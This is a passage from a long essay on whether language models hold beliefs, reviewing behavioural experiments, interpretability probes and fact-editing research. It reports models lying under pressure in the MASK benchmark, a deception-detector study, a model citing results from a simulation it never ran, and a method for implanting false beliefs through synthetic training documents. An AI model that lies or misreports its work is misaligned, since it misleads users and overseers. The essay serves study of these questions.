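In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin turned this idea into an experiment. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's medical details (one was a man of 70 with no diabetes or high blood pressure) and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work to eliminate the rest, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and forecast which of two groups would give the higher average answer.

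For each case, the model responded to sixteen prompts. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to pick a range of probabilities or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether to screen the patient, while the rest described when screening was worthwhile in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
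- Assume that missing the disease costs nine times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

These come to the same thing. If the probability of disease is p, the expected cost of not screening is 9p and the expected cost of screening is 1 − p, so screening is better when

9p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.1

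The bet is also worth taking above 10%. Smolin and Wilder used four versions of each description, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

They then supposed that the model has a degree of belief, z, that the patient is ill. It lies between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe it directly. For each kind of decision, they assumed that z is related to the probability of acting by

logit Pr(act) = a + b logit(z)

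The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The number b, which must be positive, measures how strongly the decision depends on the degree of belief. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −a/b.

A made-up example shows what b does. Suppose a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 10%. Model A has a = 2.2 and b = 1, and Model B has a = 6.6 and b = 3. For both, −a/b is −2.2, the logit of almost exactly 10%, so both switch from mostly not screening to mostly screening at the right point. Now let z be 0.15, whose logit is about −1.73. The formula gives 2.2 − 1.73 = 0.47 for Model A, which corresponds to screening 61% of the time, and 6.6 − 5.20 = 1.40 for Model B, which corresponds to 80%.

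| Degree of belief (z) | Model A screens | Model B screens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 1% |
| 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | 61% | 80% |
| 30% | 79% | 98% |

Model B behaves more like a believer, because its decisions depend much more on how likely it judges the illness to be. If Model B's degree of belief is 2%, it almost certainly won't recommend screening. At the same degree of belief, Model A would still recommend screening for about one patient in six, and its belief wouldn't explain why. If b were close to zero, z would hardly affect the decision, and there would be little reason to call z a belief about the patient.

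### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from most of the cases and held back the rest. For each held-back case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements.

One measure of success was concordance, the share of pairs of patients with different model responses that the prediction put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder found concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the responses (R²). Less capable models did much worse. Their decisions still tended to follow z, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

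A single number can in principle encode any pattern of behaviour if one may choose how to decode it, so accurate predictions would be unimpressive if the formula could fit anything. Smolin and Wilder therefore required a simple relation in which a higher z always makes acting more likely. Allowing more complicated curves, or giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. They also estimated the relation from two of the three ways of describing the decision and used it to predict decisions described in the third way, then did the same with the three domains. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models even when both the description and the domain were new, but got considerably worse for the weaker ones.

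Asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to measure z. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. For weak models, it had much less.

A model's decisions can depend strongly on z without following the instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to screen a patient under the equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether this is irrational, because a cautious person might also dislike bets. They suggest that these models have something like degrees of belief but don't reliably convert them into numbers or apply a stated rule to them. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

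Every prompt repeated the patient's details, so two responses might agree just because both depend on his age, not because both depend on a belief. A simple hospital program that calculated a risk from those details and compared it with a threshold would do very well on the test, yet most people would hesitate to say that it believes the patient is ill. Passing the test in one domain is therefore a fairly modest achievement, though Smolin and Wilder's results are more impressive than the program's would be, because the models were not built for any of the three tasks.

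### When a model doesn't act on what it says

Other researchers have found that what models do can contradict what they say. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely certain future events were. They then showed the models the odds from a prediction market and asked them to bet. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its own stated probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

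Most of these models could work out the right bet on a coin toss, so they understood the task. Even if they learned from the market odds and revised their opinions, that doesn't explain why they changed sides. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the market odds imply 95%, moving part of the way towards the market should make the model bet less against the event, but still against it. The models may have misread the instructions, which stressed that they should bet in line with their beliefs. A model that thinks an event likely might take this to mean betting that it will happen, however poor the odds.

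Pal and colleagues also gave the models a different goal, which made large losses count for more. The direction of the bets under the two goals correlated at around 90%, so something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, even if it wasn't the probability the models reported.

In two further experiments, the same models behaved more sensibly. When they were less confident, they generally made more use of a search tool that gave reliably correct answers. They were also more likely to defend an answer against a user's challenge when they were more confident of it. Both tendencies were moderate, and well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, were not reliably better at acting on that confidence.

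More recent results are mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), five models chose a series of experiments, and their stated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs inferred from their choices. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the models' stated confidence predicted whether they would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether they were right. This makes their answers harder to rely on, but it is roughly what we would expect if the confidence reflected a belief, since people also act on false beliefs.

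*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that could often say how uncertain they were but didn't become more cautious when a wrong answer carried a severe penalty. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers gave models questions that the material provided couldn't settle. When the researchers added more made-up evidence, the models committed to an answer 48 percentage points more often, while the probabilities they stated moved only about 3 points away from 50%. Twelve frontier models made one error in 859 answers to similar questions that the material did settle, so the problem wasn't a general inability to use evidence.

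If a person said a question was a toss-up but answered it anyway when she was free to decline, we might think she was guessing, or that she felt surer than she admitted. To decide which, we would want to know what she had to gain by answering. That is hard to work out for a model, because training may have given it a strong tendency to answer regardless of what it believes.

### Knowing more than one says

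In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for tests that don't require knowing a model's goals. They ask whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its goals, could hold the model's stated belief and act as the model does, and they show that such an agent would have to meet two conditions.

The first condition is that the stated belief must sum up whatever the agent knows about the question. Suppose that a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only forty of them. If those forty turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are more appropriate if the patient is ill. This condition is needed because a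 model that reported random probabilities and acted at random would meet the first.

Yamin and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks, including feverish and crying infants, heart disease and diabetes. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. None of the sixteen combinations of model and task met the first condition perfectly. On average, knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models came closer to meeting the second condition. Only one combination clearly violated it, although in six others the models' choices didn't clearly shift in the right way.

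The discrepancies are small for the better models, and people can show similar ones. An experienced nurse may judge two patients to be at the same risk and still worry more about one of them. We might conclude that her stated probability isn't quite what she believes, but hardly that she has no beliefs about her patients.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model has the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to surviving an attempt at refutation, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

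### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Believers should also respond to new evidence. Bayes' rule says by how much:

new odds = old odds × how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

If the odds of kidney disease are 15 to 85, and a test result is twice as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't, the new odds are 30 to 85. The probability rises from 15% to about 26%.

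Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule, judged by the models' own probabilities. Some ways of getting a model to take in evidence produced nearly perfect updates. With others, the model seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' explicit picture of the world is inaccurate, so reasoning correctly from it leads to worse conclusions. As with the diagnoses, the model's responses apparently draw on information that its stated probabilities don't contain.

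Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If someone thinks one result has a 60% chance and the only alternative has a 50% chance, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each at prices they consider fair. They will pay 1.10 in total and get back exactly 1, whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and anyone whose probabilities break the basic rules of probability is open to one. One forecasting question in the experiment was whether a new Spider-Man film would get a rating of 95% or higher. It would be incoherent to think this more likely than a rating of 90% or higher.

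Filbry and colleagues could construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens) more than half the time for almost every model and rule they tested when they asked related questions in separate conversations. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

A person answering a psychologist's questions remembers her earlier answers and can keep later ones consistent with them. To test her the way a model is tested across separate conversations, the psychologist would have to erase her memory after each answer. People never face that test, so it would be unfair to conclude from contradictions across conversations that models are less coherent than people. But the contradictions also suggest that some of a model's coherence within a conversation comes from rereading its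 earlier answers, which makes that coherence weaker evidence of a single underlying belief.

Filbry and colleagues also had models identify fictional proteins from experimental results, using probabilities stated in the prompt. Models did badly when they had to answer immediately, but the newer ones came close to the exact answer when they could reason first. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but could not run one, so it either made crude approximations or reported results from a simulation it had never run. It solved the problem once it could run code.

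These calculations are impressive, but a student could do them in an exercise without believing anything about the invented proteins. Filbry and colleagues got more relevant evidence from a game of Twenty Questions, in which they compared each model's guesses about a hidden animal with its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning made the models much more consistent here too, and the best stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

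*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in the games it studied at first updated in a roughly Bayesian way but got worse as play went on, so longer interactions may be harder for them.

People don't obey these rules very well either. They judge the same choice differently depending on how it is described, and some will defend the opposite of an opinion they gave a few minutes earlier. Smolin and Wilder point out that every kind of inconsistency critics find in models also occurs in people. Anyone who thinks such failures rule out belief in a model has to explain why they don't rule it out in Heddy.

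*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that writing out their reasoning makes models more like people in how they accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices, though they still gather information differently. But when models make mistakes similar to people's, that doesn't show that their minds are similar, since a model trained on human writing may pick up human errors from it.

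### What a prompt can change

The people in the park could be led to argue against their own opinions on surveillance, but a sheet of paper would not have persuaded them that they were someone else. A model, however, can apparently lose track of its identity rather easily. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind describe telling Gemini, in its standing instructions, that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. After that, it was very hard to get Gemini to acknowledge that it was Gemini, although convincing evidence could do it. Telling the model to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect, so in the first case Gemini wasn't simply obeying an instruction to keep up an act. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

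This is stranger in a person than in a model. Heddy has a lifetime of memories of being Heddy, while a model at the start of a conversation has little to go on except its training and instructions. It may be reasonable for the model to accept a plausible instruction as testimony. But ascribing beliefs to it is awkward when a small change of wording can make the difference between a change of mind and a performance.

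Beliefs also vary between instances of the same model, even when they start from the same information. In each domain, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of thirty cases five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An instance's own responses generally predicted its behaviour better than responses from another instance that had reasoned differently, but the other instance's responses still helped.

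So an instance can form a view about a patient, as the agents in different folders did about the file. However, its reasoning doesn't completely settle that view, since the other half of the variation was between answers that followed exactly the same reasoning.

Smith and colleagues identify two other reasons why beliefs are harder to read in models than in animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is, but we know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything. Also, a model that only converses acts only by saying things, so we can't check its statements against other behaviour. If it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement reflects its belief. If an agent with tools says that a file is missing and then opens it, we can trust the action over the statement.

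### Telling a lie from a mistake

This affects attempts to find out whether models lie. Someone who says something false may be lying or mistaken, and many tests that developers present as honesty tests only count false answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark*, using the traditional definition of a lie, which depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

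Their benchmark consists of 1,500 examples, each built around a claim they know to be true or false. To find out what the model believes, they ask about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the model says it doesn't know or gives inconsistent answers, they record that it has no belief. In a separate conversation, they pressure the model to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client who would be embarrassed by the truth. Another language model then identifies what each response says about the claim, and a program compares the results.

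In the missing-file example, if the file is in its folder but the agent says under neutral questioning that it is missing, the agent is mistaken. It is still only mistaken if it repeats this to an impatient manager. If it says under neutral questioning that the file is there but tells the manager that it is missing, this counts as a lie under MASK. An agent that wrongly thought the file was missing but told the manager it was there would also have lied, even though its statement was true.

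Ren and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the models in their main list lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, and if anything they lied more. Those models are now old, but the contrast shows why it is useful to measure accuracy and honesty separately.

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They acknowledge the debate over whether models believe things as people do, and offer this as a practical definition. In these terms, they found that models under pressure often contradict what they say when asked neutrally. That is worth knowing, but to call it lying in the ordinary sense, we also need to assume that the neutral answer reflects a belief, that the model still has this belief in the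 conversation where it is under pressure, and that it means to mislead someone. The benchmark doesn't test for intent, which Ren and colleagues instead tried to build into the situations.

In some cases the second assumption looks doubtful. If telling Gemini that it is Qwen can change what it believes about itself, other prompts might also change a belief they were only meant to put under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence for the false claim.

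Whether the model intends to deceive is a bigger problem. Smith and colleagues examined a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own straight posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked newer, larger models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, the models mostly said no, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. So Gemini may have been writing a scene in which a character lies. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, and an answer given afterwards doesn't show how the model interpreted the scene at the time. Still, MASK would count this performance as a lie, even though an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying.

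### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder concede that someone could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist might conclude from the results that the strongest models do have beliefs, at least in the domains tested. A representationalist will want to know what produces the pattern of answers. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel can welcome the results but will require many more dispositions, including dispositions to feel surprise or conviction, which multiple-choice answers cannot reveal.

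Even those who care only about the folk role of belief should want more evidence, because these experiments test some parts of that role much better than others. They give good evidence that what capable models say is connected with what they choose, but less evidence about how beliefs combine with desires, since the prompts usually told the model what to aim for. Heddy, by contrast, boards up her windows without being told that she wants the house to survive.

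Inference is also only partly tested. Someone who believes that a patient has kidney disease will draw many conclusions unrelated to screening. She will steer him away from certain painkillers, expect particular lab results, and wonder whether his brother should see a doctor. Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen questions about each patient, but all were about the same unknown fact. Testing whether the belief affects a model's other answers would require questions about other topics, such as which painkillers the patient can take.

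Smolin and Wilder barely tested perception, because the models mostly read descriptions that other people had written. They also didn't test whether a belief lasts while a model carries out a task. Each decision was a single response to a single prompt, and they propose studying longer tasks next. The agent that looked for the configuration file, by contrast, had to find out for itself that the folder was empty, and then keep track of this while it wrote a new file, restarted the service and told the programmer what it had done.

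## Looking for beliefs inside a model

If an agent keeps track of an empty folder from one step to the next, some state inside the model must carry that information. For representationalists, the agent believes the file is missing only if this state represents the file as missing and the agent uses it as a believer uses a belief.

Such a state should be easier to look for in a model than in a person. Researchers who have a model's weights can read every number it computes, change a few of them and run the model again on the same input, which nobody can do with the neurons in Heddy's brain. But they still have to find out what the numbers mean.

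### Whether the activity is about anything

A belief has to be about something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against the leading philosophical theories of what makes a state about something. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. Nobody gave the model the rules or told it that players put black and white discs on a board. It still learned to propose legal moves almost every time, even in games whose opening move never appeared in its training data.

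Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carries a great deal of information about the board. But belief requires more than carrying information in this sense, because a belief can be false and this kind of information can't.

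Jerry Fodor required a representation to cause the system's behaviour. Othello-GPT's activity might only record the moves, with the probe computing the board from them. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activity so that the probe would read a square as a different colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This suggests that the model uses its representation of the board, and that the representation can be wrong.

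Fodor also thought that representations should interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence that they do so in AI models is mixed. A small network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, first memorised its examples and later developed a general method that placed the numbers on a circle. But some researchers think that Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Others have found models that do well on a task although their internal representation of it is incoherent.

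Structural theories require the relations among inner states to mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 the names of places and found that a simple probe of its activity could recover roughly where they are on a world map. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about. For example, five dots joined by lines could represent towns or friends.

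On evolutionary theories such as Ruth Millikan's, a state represents whatever it was selected for tracking. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these states were selected because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar process, because it keeps the weights that make better predictions. They doubt it matters that mutations are random and changes to the weights are not. Training rewards a model for predicting text about files, not for tracking the files themselves, but tracking them can be a way of predicting the text, as when the model needs a search result from forty lines earlier in a transcript.

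The model's contact with the world is indirect, since most of what it has learned about cats, for example, came from sentences people wrote about them. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a barometer, which can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

They conclude that language models represent the world. They add that some of these conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet a few of them to a small extent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also concludes that Othello-GPT relies on representations, and that a giant look-up table wouldn't explain its play, but it leaves open whether those representations are beliefs.

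Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. Coding agents are good evidence that models do, because these agents break a job into parts, test their own code and try something else when a plan fails. But users set the agents' goals, many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour may reflect a mix of tendencies from training and instructions instead of a coherent set of desires. Only the last of these looks like a serious obstacle, because employees also get goals from other people and memory loss doesn't rule out belief.

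Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied answers. In the second case, some of the answers are lies. They leave the question open, but expect representationalists to settle it more easily than interpretationists will, because researchers can look inside a model but have much less evidence from its behaviour than they have from people's.

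### Reading truth from two numbers

Representing the board is not enough for a model to have a belief about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for something more specific, an internal mark that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false and that affects its output. Researchers usually look for this mark with a probe.

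Suppose a model's activity after it reads a sentence consisted of two numbers, x and y, instead of thousands. Researchers give the model sentences they know to be true or false and plot x and y for each one as a point. If the true sentences land towards the upper right and the false ones towards the lower left, a probe can learn a line that separates them. Given only x and y for a new sentence, the probe then classifies it as true or false by which side of the line its point falls on.

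Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes like this in 2023, using layered networks instead of a single line. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects and included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, to check that it detected something more general than facts about cities or animals. The probes did fairly well.

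Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger model. Their probes, trained on other subjects, classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than chance. New probes, trained on data that included the original science statements and some negated statements about companies, still classified only 53–60% of the negated science statements correctly.

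A made-up example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. One probe adds x and y, while another uses x alone. Each classifies a sentence as true if its result is positive.

| Sentence | Activity (x, y) | x + y | x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 3, true | 1, true |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −3, false | −1, false |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −1, false | 1, true |
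| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 1, true | −1, false |

Both probes classify every sentence without "not" correctly, so training only on such sentences gives no reason to prefer the better probe. The probe that adds the numbers gets every negated sentence wrong, because the relationship between y and truth reverses in negated sentences.

Later research suggests that something similar happens in real models. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in the models' activity, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a direction that carries over from one set of statements to another. The failures of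 2023 were therefore due at least as much to the probes and their training data as to the models.

Probes also find only what researchers train them to find, and newer tools are designed to avoid this limit. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into many features without labelled examples. Activation oracles, described in December 2025, are language models trained to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these oracles can uncover unwanted tendencies that a model picked up in further training.

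### Training a probe without the answers

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. They used pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the model treats one as true, it should treat the other as false, so the probe's two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, should add up to 1. They trained the probe to make this penalty small:

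(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first part of the penalty penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.6 and 0.4, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.16. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the total is only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards near certainty even if the model is unsure, so the probe's numbers can't be the model's degrees of belief.

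The probe can also get a tiny penalty without finding truth, by giving almost 1 to any sentence without "not" and almost 0 to any sentence with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activity to remove this clue, but the adjustment didn't work on the sentences that Levinstein and Herrmann used, and the probes consistently learned to detect "not".

### Four standards for a belief-like state

To avoid mistakes like these, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and they think the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief.

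Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about subjects we expect the model to know well. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and states that were mostly wrong wouldn't explain it. The probes that got most negated sentences wrong fail this standard. But a probe that passes may be detecting something other than truth. To label sentences reliably, researchers need uncontroversial ones, and nearly all uncontroversial truths are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detected what most people believe would get the same score.

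Coherence requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The probe that responds to the word "not" gives opposite labels to a sentence and its negation, as it should, but it would also label both "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is larger than seven" as true.

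Uniformity requires the same signal to mark truth whatever the subject. Marks and Tegmark found cases that fail this standard, in which the direction that marked truth for ordinary sentences about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for the investigators' convenience. A model might use one signal for cities and another for numbers and still track truth well, though it would be harder to read. Heddy's neighbours don't assume that her brain stores beliefs about ferries and boards in the same format, so a model that fails this standard could still have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

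The use requirement is that the model use the state as a belief when it produces its output. This is closer to what the neighbours care about. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing the tips, but his forecasts aren't what his uncle believes, and his uncle goes on buying the wrong stocks. A probe might similarly extract accurate verdicts from a model even though nothing in the model relies on them.

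Models often depend less than one might expect on information that a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from a language model's activity and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a piece of information was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. Something similar could hold for information about whether a statement is true.

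To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see how the model's behavior changes. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then altered the internal activity that seemed to mark truth. They could make models treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is good evidence that the models used that activity to answer this kind of question, but people use their beliefs for much more than judging whether sentences are true.

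Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test. Suppose a model is advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", a model that uses this state as a belief might recommend the newspaper. The prediction depends on what else is happening in the model, since the change would have a different effect if the model were trying to get the person wet. Researchers don't yet understand models well enough to run such tests across many subjects and tasks.

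### Adding and removing single facts

A person can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted that a network could gain or lose facts one at a time if it spread its information widely. Researchers have since tried to change single facts in language models.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a way to change weights in one layer so that a model would, say, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same, as if a single belief had been replaced. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits could work just as well in layers other than those where a fact appeared to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't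 show that the fact had its own location in the model.

Changing one belief should also change related ones. If Heddy came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, she would stop expecting to see it on a boat trip down the Seine. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods for editing facts in a model produce consequences like this, and found that the methods often failed. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

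An edit can be too broad or too narrow. If editing the tower's location also changed the model's answers about whales, the fact would not have been separate from unrelated facts. If the edit changed only a few sentences about the tower, it would have given the model a new phrase but hardly a new belief. Models can also learn facts too narrowly in ordinary training. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that can complete "A is B" fails on "B is A".

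*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of implanting a false claim in a model and tests how deeply the model comes to believe it. The most successful method was to train the model further on many documents, written by a language model, that presuppose the claim. If the documents described an invented bridge across a real river, for example, Slocum and colleagues would check whether the claim affects answers to questions only indirectly related to it, such as a rough estimate of the traffic in a nearby town. They would also check whether the model sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether probes can distinguish the claim from things the model learned in the usual way.

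Prompts and direct edits to the weights did not implant claims deeply by these measures. Training on documents often did, and the resulting claims behaved much like genuine knowledge. But under pressure, models tended to abandon claims that contradicted basic facts about the world, and probes could often distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge. These failures don't count against belief in the successful cases, since people also find it hard to go on believing something that conflicts with nearly everything else they know.

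This is fairly close to what folk psychology predicts when someone gains a belief. The model acquires one claim, draws conclusions from it and defends it. But further training can change weights throughout the model, so the result doesn't show that the claim is a separate item inside it. Representationalists who want an inner sentence for each belief will need more evidence. Those who agree with Frances Egan that ordinary speakers have no opinion about how beliefs are stored can be satisfied if the model's statements and behavior show that it gains and loses facts separately.

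All this concerns what a model learns in training, whereas the agent learned about the missing file without any change to its weights. The philosopher Grace Helton gives a reason to think the difference matters. She argues that people are obliged to revise a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that they can't be obliged to do what they can't do. It follows that a state someone is unable to revise is not a belief. Nothing a user says will change the weights, so the facts stored there might not be beliefs.

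Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's activity does change with evidence in the prompt, so a model could have beliefs in its activity even if what it stores in its weights doesn't count as belief. On this view, the agent's state about the file is a better candidate for belief than its stored knowledge that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Someone who thinks the stored knowledge is belief could reply that a model sometimes accepts a correction about Trenton and reasons from it for the rest of the conversation, much as a forgetful person might.

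### Whether inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify a belief from a model's inner activity unless they also see what the model does in many different settings. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A programmer in a hurry might proceed as if a file were missing, because writing a new one takes a minute and a thorough search takes an hour. If the old file contained a customer's only records, she would search. Her belief about the file is the same in both situations, but whether she accepts that it is missing depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

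A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may give the same reading for a belief and for something the model merely accepts. Like belief, acceptance influences output, can concern any subject and has to be fairly coherent, so it could pass much of Herrmann and Levinstein's test. Friedman and Duede add that researchers may read their own concepts into a model. Results for Othello-GPT look very different depending on whether researchers search for black and white squares or for squares that belong to the player whose turn it is.

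They take their general lesson from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Researchers who exposed the fish to signals across the whole body discovered how two fish avoid jamming each other's signals. The researchers realised that prey produces narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

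This is a good argument for combining the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could read the same internal signal while changing how strong the evidence is and how serious a mistake would be. If the signal changed with the evidence but not with the seriousness of a mistake, it would look more like belief than acceptance. Behaviour alone can be ambiguous, because an agent that writes a new file might believe that the old one is missing, accept it for convenience, or be pretending. Friedman and Duede agree that research on inner mechanisms is worth pursuing, but they don't think it is the main part of the answer.

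They would also rather study what models do than settle whether models have mental states. That may be the quickest way to decide how far to trust an agent, but it doesn't answer the question about belief. Their case for studying behaviour has become stronger in one respect, because agents that work for hours provide much more of it to study. Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because the ones they discussed did no long-term planning and could do little except produce text.

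Other critics accept that beliefs are inner representations but argue that neither probes nor interventions have yet found a state in a leading model that has the right content and also plays the role of a belief. Othello-GPT is not a leading model, and a truth signal shows only how a model classifies a sentence it has just read. Many of the features that researchers find represent a single concept, such as a city, rather than a claim about it.

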